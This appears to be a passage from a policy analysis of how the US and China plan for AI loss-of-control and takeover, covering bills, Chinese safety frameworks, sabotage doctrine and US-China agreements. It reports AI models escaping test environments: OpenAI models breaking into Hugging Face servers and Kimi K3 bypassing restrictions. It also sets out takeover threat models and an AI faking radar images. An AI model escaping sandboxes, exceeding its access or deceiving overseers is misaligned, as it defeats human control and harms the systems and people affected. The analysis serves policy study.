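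There is some evidence that no detailed plan existed in 2025. When RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise that spring, current and former officials doubted that the government could shut down computer systems on a large scale. They might have known of a well-rehearsed plan if there was one, although the government has had time to write one since.

In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto adviser, wrote on X that predictions of doom had depended on a rapid takeoff in which one model left the others behind. He argued that the leading models instead had similar abilities. This is a reasonable objection to the argument that a single system will gain a decisive advantage, but a weaker one to the argument that control could be lost gradually, which could happen with many evenly matched systems. His post also predates METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly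 doubled.

Other parts of the government have come much closer to the dominance doctrine. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first. The Manhattan Project was a secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, driven by fear that Germany would build one first, so the comparison makes little sense if AI is just another industry.

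The United States may not have a single view of advanced AI. An intelligence agency could assume that advanced AI will decide the next war while the labour department assumes that it will change some jobs, and nobody has to reconcile these assumptions until a crisis forces a decision.

### Company leaders

The heads of American AI companies discuss extinction more openly than the government does, though they keep building. Basu reports that Anthropic warned in its investor prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while describing a path to a valuation of over $2 trillion. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in late 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI without limits. According to Giella, he also urged leaders not to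 hand society over to AI. He worries about both a sudden loss of control and a gradual handover.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most detailed proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

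The waiting period responds specifically to the fast scenario. It would interrupt the cycle in which each AI helps build a better one, at the point where, according to the classic argument, progress would accelerate out of control. But 90 days would help only if testers could recognise a dangerous system in that time, including one that was trying to look safe. The delay would apply only to companies under American law, so a Chinese rival less than three months behind could catch up during a single wait. Believers in the dominance doctrine would care a great deal about this, but it would make no difference to someone who expects the first superintelligence to kill everyone.

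Amodei seems to partly hold both positions. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in AI and limit its adversaries' access to chips. The two positions are compatible because a large lead would make it easier to wait, but they are harder to combine if the effort to gain that lead convinces China that it has to rush.

Axios reported in December that Sacks had dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones can, so the rules might protect Anthropic from competitors. That would be a reason to design the rules carefully or to suspect Amodei's motives, but it isn't evidence about whether a loss of control is likely or how far it would spread. Sacks and Amodei both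 welcomed the September Accord, but Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Company employees have gone further in asking for international cooperation. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, released on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An international effort makes sense if an accident anywhere could harm Americans, since domestic rules would be enough if each country suffered only from its own accidents. The signatories are a self-selected group, so we can't infer from the letter what most employees think.

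### Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI before it, none of them law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in when the government could step in:

| Proposal | Main features | Situation it leaves open |
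|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | A developer takes risks that no standard forbids |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A model escapes from the laboratory before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A crisis comes before the rules take effect, since most would take 18 months to start |

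The last column is an inference from the main features, and the full bills may partly close these gaps.

Approval before release suits a gradual loss of control, in which the harm comes from widespread use. It is less useful against a fast takeover that begins inside a company. The SAFE AI Act is best suited to that scenario because its evaluators would work inside companies. But even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, most of it would not apply until the second half of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, so the bill might take effect too late to prevent a fast takeover.

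The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This resembles Tan's proposal to penalise only the side that deploys. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful whatever their rivals do, but only if the damage is small enough for a company to pay for, which the loss of a country would not be.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. This fits the extinction doctrine better than any other proposal in Congress, since it would take the country out of the AI race rather than make the race safer. A ban in the United States alone would remove the danger of an American accident but not of a Chinese one.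 Its supporters therefore need to believe that China would also stop, or that the United States is more likely to cause a disaster.

### Sabotage as a strategy

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang combine the dominance and extinction doctrines. A state that reaches superintelligence first might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of the AI, which might then dominate everyone itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to get there first.

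*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying on a rival's project and then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could attack power stations or data centres, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. The hope is that nobody would go that far, because each side would know that a rush for superintelligence would fail. The paper advises states to keep data centres away from cities and to be clear about which actions would provoke which response. It also warns against an American Manhattan Project for AI, because China would probably notice and try to stop it.

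How much a state should risk to stop its rival depends partly on how far an accident would spread. In the earlier numerical example, preventing the rival's deployment is worth 200 to a state that would suffer fully from the accident, but only 20 to one that expects most of the harm to stay abroad.

If both states also fear domination, they would behave similarly despite disagreeing about how far an accident would spread. Suppose each counts living under a rival with a well-controlled superintelligence as a harm of 500. The 80% chance of that outcome adds 400 to the value of prevention for each state, for totals of 600 and 420. Most of the motive for sabotage then comes from the rival's possible success, which may be why the strategy can appeal to people with different doctrines.

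Sabotage also depends on how fast the takeover happens. If a project went from ordinary to unstoppable in two weeks, its rivals might find out too late. If people lost control gradually, as thousands of companies and ministries each handed a little more work to AI, there would be no single project to attack. Better algorithms could also make sabotage harder, by letting a developer do with a small, hidden data centre what once took a huge, visible one.

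The threat could also backfire. A state that expected an attack on its data centres might hide them, which would make inspections harder, or deploy its system early before anyone could destroy it. A missile strike on a nuclear power's territory could start a war worse than the accident it was meant to prevent.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, recommends preparing for both cooperation and confrontation. It advises the United States to open diplomatic channels with China to discuss the possible arrival of artificial general intelligence. It also recommends that Washington hold an exercise on blocking a Chinese project of this kind, covering both the circumstances that would justify such a step and the means of carrying it out. Either step could be sensible alone, but if China learned of the exercise, its diplomats might take the talks less seriously.

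### How much time do officials think they have?

A RAND exercise called Two Moonshots suggests that American policy could change a great deal if officials changed their minds about timing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise, which had the same format as Robot Insurgency, with one person playing the National Security Advisor and leading the discussion. The scenario combined an immediate crisis with a sign that more powerful AI was coming. Participants had to assess what this meant for the United States and recommend a response.

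The exercise is part of a series that ran 52 sessions across nine scenarios in one year, according to a post about the project by Rich Girven of RAND. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders took part. Girven reports more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 people per two-hour session.

In Two Moonshots, participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Many of the available policies take years. A government that expects a rival to reach artificial general intelligence in 2035 can build power stations, train inspectors and negotiate a treaty. If it expects this in six months, it has to rely on the agencies, agreements and computers it already has, and threats or sabotage may look more attractive because they are quick. Two officials who agree about who would suffer from a loss of control could therefore still give the president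 opposite advice if they expect different timelines.

The result also fits Abraham and colleagues' finding that restraint is easier to sustain while artificial general intelligence seems far away. But the participants had only two hours to decide, and none of them had to answer to voters or risk a real war. The exercise is better evidence of how experts reason when told to hurry than of what a president would do.

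## Which scenario does China plan for?

Chinese official texts describe two main dangers. Technical experts and, since November 2026, the Communist Party's main theory journal have warned that AI could escape control and threaten humanity. The minister of state security is more concerned about people using AI to cause disorder in China and weaken the Party. Most of China's concrete measures are rules for Chinese companies and plans for domestic emergencies. These would help most in an accident small enough for a functioning government to handle. Officials do not appear to have published a view on whether an escaped AI would harm every country or mainly the one that built it.

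The four most important texts differ in authority as well as content:

| Text | Issuer and authority | Main danger | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Technical bodies under the internet regulator; not binding | AI that copies itself and seeks power | Humanity |
| Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai (July 2026) | China's top leader; sets priorities but is not law | Loss of control, misuse and unequal access to AI | All countries |
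| Chen Yixin's essay (September 2026) | Minister of state security | Disinformation and cyberattacks | China and the Party's rule |
| *Qiushi* article (November 2026) | The Party's theory journal; experts dispute its weight | AI whose goals conflict with human expectations | Humanity |

### The safety frameworks

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI, oversees the AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's annual updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence over AI policy.

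The first version of the framework, from September 2024, already included a loss-of-control scenario. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Framework 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. Its preface described recent AI progress as "beyond expectation", according to Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025).

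In a leap in intelligence, AI abilities would grow quickly, but control could still take years to pass from people to AI. The scenario also sets AI against humans in general, so it doesn't show which countries the drafters expect to suffer first. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the framework's principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. The idea that AI could endanger humanity therefore appeared in semi-official Chinese writing well before the *Qiushi* article.

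Companies don't have to follow the framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) value it mainly as evidence of how China's AI policy community thinks. They add that it could preview future technical standards and perhaps regulations.

Framework 2.0 grades AI risks on a five-level scale from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. These criteria suit a gradual loss of control, in which the danger grows as more institutions rely on AI. They are less suited to a fast takeover by a system still in the laboratory, because nobody outside would be using it yet.

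The regulator's experts published a third version in September 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that it explicitly adds loss-of-control risks, but both earlier versions already contained them. An earlier Carnegie Endowment article traces concern about these risks to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and senior figures from China's AI community later joined international discussions of extinction risk. This history makes it less likely that Chinese officials took up the subject in 2026 only to impress foreigners.

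### Plans for an emergency

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines in August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy. The guidelines also call for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies, as Chen and Gu (2026) note in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, an article in the state-run Global Times. In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. The new article commits the government to closer monitoring and assessment of AI risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

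Rules for AI agents followed in May 2026. According to Reuters, the regulator and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The rules list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions.

An emergency plan is useful only if somebody is left to carry it out, so these measures fit an accident in one company, city or industry much better than a fast worldwide takeover. This doesn't prove that officials consider such a takeover unlikely, since governments also write far more about disasters they can survive, such as floods, than about asteroid strikes.

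China might be better able than the United States to contain an accident at home, because the state has more control over networks. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the government cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months. Officials in RAND's exercise, who had no comparable precedent to draw on, doubted that Washington could manage a large shutdown. However, isolating a region wouldn't stop an AI already running in its data centres.

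According to AI Safety in China, a senior Chinese legal scholar has argued that the government should have the authority to pause the development or use of AI systems that pose existential risks. This proposal fits the fast scenario better than the agent rules do, because it would let officials intervene before anything had gone wrong, though it would still cover only systems within China's reach.

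### Xi's speech in Shanghai

At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Yuan (2026), in *人工智能向何处去？* ("Where Is AI Heading?"), also reports Xi's view that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people need to improve measures against losing control. Such a speech has no legal force, but officials and companies treat it as a guide to what Xi wants because he has more authority than anyone else in the Chinese system.

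Xi had already called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response at a meeting of the Party leadership in April 2025. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati identifies the explicit reference to loss of control as new. Xi had used the phrase in January about future technologies generally, but this was his first known use of it about AI specifically.

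What Xi meant by control is less certain. Arcesati points out that in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay that used the word more broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. That is close to the concern about gradual loss of control.

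Xi also distinguished between "inherent" risks and those that arise from how people use AI. Arcesati thinks this may mean Xi worries about flaws in the models themselves, but doesn't think it establishes that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, in the same collection, sees a "subtle but meaningful" change in posture, because Chinese leaders used to mention safety only briefly and near the end of their speeches. Lu thinks the change came partly from Chinese models approaching the frontier. A government has more reason to fear losing control of its own AI when it is powerful.

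In the speech, Xi treated the harms as shared by all countries and criticised governments that put their own security above that of others. He also warned of a new historical injustice if poorer countries were left behind. That harm would fall unevenly, but it would come from having too little AI.

### The security minister's essay

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. According to Puel (2026), *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's Great Fear of AI"), his essay of 13 September 2026 appeared in an outlet of the internet regulator. A minister's essay shows what his ministry considers important, but other parts of the government may have different priorities.

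Chen names six principal risks, including one to the security of the political regime, as Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) ranks social stability first among Chen's concerns, with deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" as the threats. It ranks cyberthreats that make it easier to collect sensitive personal data second. The essay doesn't mention human extinction.

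Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes a warning about people making hostile use of AI against China's political system, institutions and ideology. Reuters reports that Chen singled out two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Even a perfectly controlled American AI could cause this kind of harm by doing what its users wanted.

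Chen's essay appeared days after Anthropic researchers warned of human extinction, and Chinese state media dismissed calls for a slowdown. But Chen would probably have written about hostile use anyway, since his ministry deals with spies and saboteurs, so the essay is not necessarily a reply to the Americans. Nor does the omission of extinction show that he has taken a position on it.

Chinese readers also heard about the extinction warnings, which the Global Times reported on 10 September, according to a translation in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026). The same newspaper attacked Anthropic's proposal to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. These positions are compatible, because an official could accept that AI might escape control and still suspect that a slowdown proposed by the leading American company would preserve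 the American lead.

### Does the *Qiushi* article mark a change of policy?

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published a much more drastic warning. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes the article as warning that an "intelligence explosion" could lead AI to develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. It matters little whose laboratory an AI came from if it endangers all of humanity, so this warning is closer to the fast worldwide scenario than anything in Xi's speech or Chen's essay.

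Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. More cautious readers think it may be the journal's own view and note that it doesn't call for slowing down. Both could be right, because strong language doesn't have to come with a new policy.

Earlier writing from the same publisher gives some support to the idea that opinion has shifted. In June 2026, an essay by Yang Jianlei in Red Flag Manuscript's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?") called panic about machines replacing humans a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang considered AI a tool with no independent consciousness.

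Six weeks later, the *Qiushi* website published Zhong (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Should Take the Blame if AI Escapes Control?"), a commentary on an accident at OpenAI. Researchers had relaxed the safety limits on two models to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The models broke out of the test environment, inferred that the platform Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and got into its servers. Zhong compared the models to an exam candidate who runs out of the room to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong also reported growing support for the view that loss of control is a real risk, and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that humans completely lose control.

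Within about five months, the publisher went from calling some fears of AI a misunderstanding to warning about human survival. But these pieces were written by different people, who may simply disagree. The July commentary also quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of an AI takeover mostly project human behaviour onto machines. Three texts are too few to distinguish a change in the Party's position from an ordinary range of opinion.

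Zhong recommended little change to existing policy. In the commentary, Zhong rejected any refusal to develop or use AI, blamed the accident on America's market-led approach, and asked for better governance alongside continued growth. If Chinese leaders also believed that American developers are unusually careless, this belief could encourage them to hurry. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own AI is safer has an extra reason to deploy first.

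Translation adds to the uncertainty. *Qiushi* used the phrase *zhineng baofa* instead of *zhineng baozha*, the more usual Chinese term for an intelligence explosion. Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which could be rapid progress across the whole industry without any AI repeatedly redesigning itself. The warning about human survival is alarming either way, but it clearly points to a sudden takeoff only if the phrase means an intelligence explosion.

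Binding limits on self-improving systems, or a similar warning from Xi himself, would be much stronger evidence of a change in policy than another article.

### What laboratory leaders expect

The heads of Chinese AI companies now talk openly about AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu is aiming for a "fully self-training" model next, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". Neither description sounds like fear of losing control of the technology. But Thorbecke reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has also said self-improvement will require international cooperation, so that it is safe for "not just one country, but for all the world". His concern for other countries makes sense only if an accident could cross borders.

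In jacquesthibs's view, Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take human-level AI seriously but don't expect superintelligence. This is one observer's impression, and jacquesthibs notes in the same post that opinion could change quickly.

ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* finds that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to human-level AI, but that their vision differs from the rapid, software-driven explosion familiar in Silicon Valley. It also notes that China's latest Five-Year Plan treats human-level AI as a separate goal from general-purpose large models.

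Others give less weight to that goal. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di contrasts China's practical emphasis on specialised applications with America's pursuit of a breakthrough. The Wire China warns against concluding from this emphasis that China doesn't believe in human-level AI. A government can put today's models into factories while its laboratories work on much more powerful ones, and the factories' income can help pay for the research.

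Someone who expects human-level AI but not superintelligence has less reason to fear a sudden worldwide takeover, because no single system would be clever enough to defeat every government. They would more naturally worry about unemployment, misuse and accidents, which can affect one country more than another. This view may underestimate the danger. Cold Takes argues that AI systems no smarter than people could take over through numbers and resources.

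Some prominent Chinese researchers expect the danger to be global. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, told a forum there in July 2026 that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, had published a conversation with Zeng about superintelligence that January. The English version, *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026), argues that safety should be the top priority.

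Companies have started to act on the possibility that their models could escape. Thorbecke cites an analysis which found that only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report that includes outside evaluations, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Such checks are justified because Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026.

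### Why fear of disorder points to national harm

The Party rules only China, so a threat to its rule is by definition a national harm. A wave of deepfakes that turned people against officials in Chengdu would do little damage to the government in Paris. Fear of disorder can also arise without a foreign adversary. In *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* ("When Machines Begin to Think, How Should Humans Get Along with Them?", People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026), the AI professor Zhu Konglin argues that without clear rules for living with AI, social conflict would quickly follow. Zhu's examples include unclear responsibility for what AI does and a widening digital divide.

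China is increasingly exposed to its own AI. According to Chen and Gu, more than 600 million people there use generative AI, and over 30% of its larger manufacturers have adopted it. A failure in a widely used Chinese model would reach Chinese hospitals and factories before most foreign ones.

A government with this fear has good reason to prefer domestic controls, because it can order companies to test their models, limit what agents may do and punish careless developers without Washington's cooperation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection, expects these controls to tighten after Xi's speech, with more testing before release and stricter rules about which models companies may publish.

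In the earlier model, this is the state that loses much more from its own accident than from its rival's. It is careful even if its rival isn't, but would give up little to stop the rival from deploying. China might therefore regulate its own companies strictly and still see little point in a treaty.

Chen's essay complicates this picture because much of the danger it describes comes from abroad. He evidently doesn't think China's internet filtering, which blocks many foreign websites, is enough protection from a foreign AI disaster, since he counts American models among the threats to critical infrastructure. Reuters reports that he called for stronger AI security across the board in response. Better defences would help against both an American hacker and an escaped American AI, while a promise to prevent accidents would not help against the hacker.

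Open-weight models also make it harder for China to rely on domestic controls. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and Schaefer notes that Xi reaffirmed this policy in Shanghai. Chinese regulators can restrict the use of a published model in China, but they cannot recall it from other countries. A dangerous flaw in such a model could harm many countries at once, even if Chinese officials mainly feared trouble at home.

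Concern for the Party's survival could also favour cooperation. Thorbecke points out that Beijing has little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they threaten the Party's hold on power. If officials came to believe that an AI built in California could remove the Party from power as easily as one built in Hangzhou, rules for Chinese companies would no longer be enough. Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, has said that no single company, industry or country can tackle AI safety alone. A publication from Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre on international security, similarly describes growing agreement among Chinese and American experts that some risks are too large for any one country to handle.

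### Translation, censorship and secrecy

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A document about *anquan* might cover AI that disobeys its makers, hackers who steal data, or articles that embarrass the government, and it often covers all three. Translators into English have to choose "safety" or "security" each time, and their choice can make a text sound much closer to, or much further from, Western debates about AI takeover than it does in Chinese.

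Censorship makes Chinese authors' silence hard to interpret, though it clearly hasn't made AI takeover a forbidden subject. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the Questions of the AI Era"), a collection from a provincial Party journal, Peking University dean Tang Shiqi (2026) asks whether humans can avoid giving up their position as rulers of the world. But Tang writes about humanity in general. A regional loss of control, in which AI captures the Chinese government while other governments survive, would be a far more sensitive subject because it would mean describing how the Party could lose power. The case most relevant to how harm varies between states may therefore also be the one that Chinese authors are least free to discuss.

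Published texts may also differ from what leaders tell one another. Arcesati notes that Xi's fullest earlier remarks on AI came from study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, and that outsiders saw only summaries. Any detailed plan for an AI that threatened the state would probably be secret, as it would be in Washington. Even in public, the message depends on the audience. Officials have dismissed talk of existential threats as American fearmongering, while experts working under the regulator have included these threats in three versions of the regulator's framework.

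Lu leaves open whether China's new attention to safety is "strategic or opportunistic". China wants other countries to adopt its models and accept its leadership on AI rules, so it would benefit from appearing responsible whatever its leaders believe. Rules that impose costs on Chinese companies are better evidence of real concern than speeches to foreign guests, but China could have other reasons for them. For example, it might ban the release of a powerful model because it fears the model would escape, or because it wants to keep the model out of American hands.

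## What have the two governments agreed to, and does it fit what they fear?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials reported a wider understanding about military AI, but neither government has published its text. These steps would help more in a limited accident than in a fast worldwide takeover. The only measure with legal force is an American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips, which fits the fear of losing the AI race.

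### Which agreements suit which fear?

If a takeover would reach every country within weeks, an agreement has to work before the dangerous system exists. The two governments would need to limit development, for instance by capping the computing power behind each new model or by forbidding AI systems to build their successors unsupervised. A report of an escape would probably come too late, and compensation would be pointless because no government would be left to pay it.

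If people lose control gradually, or in only one region, an agreement can still help after the loss of control begins. A prompt report lets other countries disconnect from the affected systems. A hotline makes a government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, which was the main worry in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Governments could also promise to help one another shut systems down, or to compensate the countries that suffer.

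A government that mainly fears domination by its rival will want to keep chips, algorithms and expertise from that rival. To do this, it needs only the consent of its own companies and a few allies, not the rival's.

The agreements only loosely match what the two governments fear. A hotline requires so little that almost any government would accept one, and a country that is behind in AI development might support limits on it simply to slow the leader. A concession is better evidence of a government's fears when it means giving up something the government values.

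| Step | Status | Expectation it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Joint political statement with no inspections | Gradual handover of military decisions |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments announced them, without public rules for their use | Limited or regional accidents |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump reported them, without details | Impossible to tell |
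| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported it | Gradual handover of military decisions |
| Chip rule, November 2026 | Binding American law that China did not agree to | Dominance |

### The nuclear statement

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that this one sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China had to accept a visible difference with a close partner. Its willingness to accept that small drawback suggests that Chinese leaders put some value on the principle.

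The statement would help most if armed forces were slowly handing their work over to AI, because it keeps people in charge of the most dangerous decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. It would help less against an AI that deceived those people, since a president who ordered a launch because an AI had faked the radar images would still formally be in control. The statement also places no limit on how powerful AI can become.

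### The September dialogue and incident channel

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed to this two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so that accident can't have been the original reason for the talks.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement calls it AI.

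Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to use the channel. Two months later, the public still didn't know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) describes the channel as little more than an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff.

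These details would matter in an emergency. When OpenAI's models attacked an American company's platform, a narrow rule would not have required Washington to tell Beijing. But if the models had copied themselves onto servers abroad, Chinese officials would have wanted to know within hours.

A channel also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The government receiving a warning also has to believe it, which is harder because a state planning a cyberattack might falsely claim that its AI had escaped. Still, officials in RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China before any crisis, and the beginnings of one now exist.

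### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Accounts differ on what the leaders agreed to at the meeting.

Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed superintelligence, without saying what the word means. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention the guardrails. In that account, Xi said the two countries "should" coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua uses "agreed" only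 for a plan to improve relations in general.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear statement. But Voice of America reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

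Bessent's words could describe two different rules. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as wanting humans involved in "any military decisions" but also as ruling out autonomy for "major military actions". Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. An AI version would break a rule that covers any decision, but perhaps not one that covers only major actions.

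An unwritten understanding can still have some effect, because both leaders command their armed forces and could order them to respect it. But other governments, and even future American and Chinese leaders, would have no text to hold anyone to.

### The chip rule

A new American export rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies now need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad, which let them use Nvidia's best products without importing any. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

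The rule fits the dominance doctrine best, since it slows Chinese companies and leaves American ones free to continue. A government that feared a Chinese accident might also want it, because Moonshot would take longer to build anything dangerous. But if the first superintelligence is likely to escape wherever it is built, slowing the companies that are behind does little to reduce the danger.

The rule could indirectly help with safety by making it easier for American companies to accept Amodei's waiting period. Washington could also offer to relax the rule in return for inspections, much as an exposed state might compensate a sheltered one. So far, the rule seems to be hurting diplomacy. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new restrictions among the main threats to the improvement in relations.

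### Why have the talks produced so little?

One explanation is mistrust. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). If he meant this, mistrust alone could have prevented any limit on development, as in Tan's model.

China had doubts too, and before the September talks its state broadcaster, CCTV, set two conditions. Washington would have to separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and show that any rules also applied to American companies. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has already gone a long way towards meeting the second condition. The government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, while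 its confidential framework for reviewing models exempts Chinese open-weight ones. However, Chinese officials can't easily check how strict the framework is, because it is confidential.

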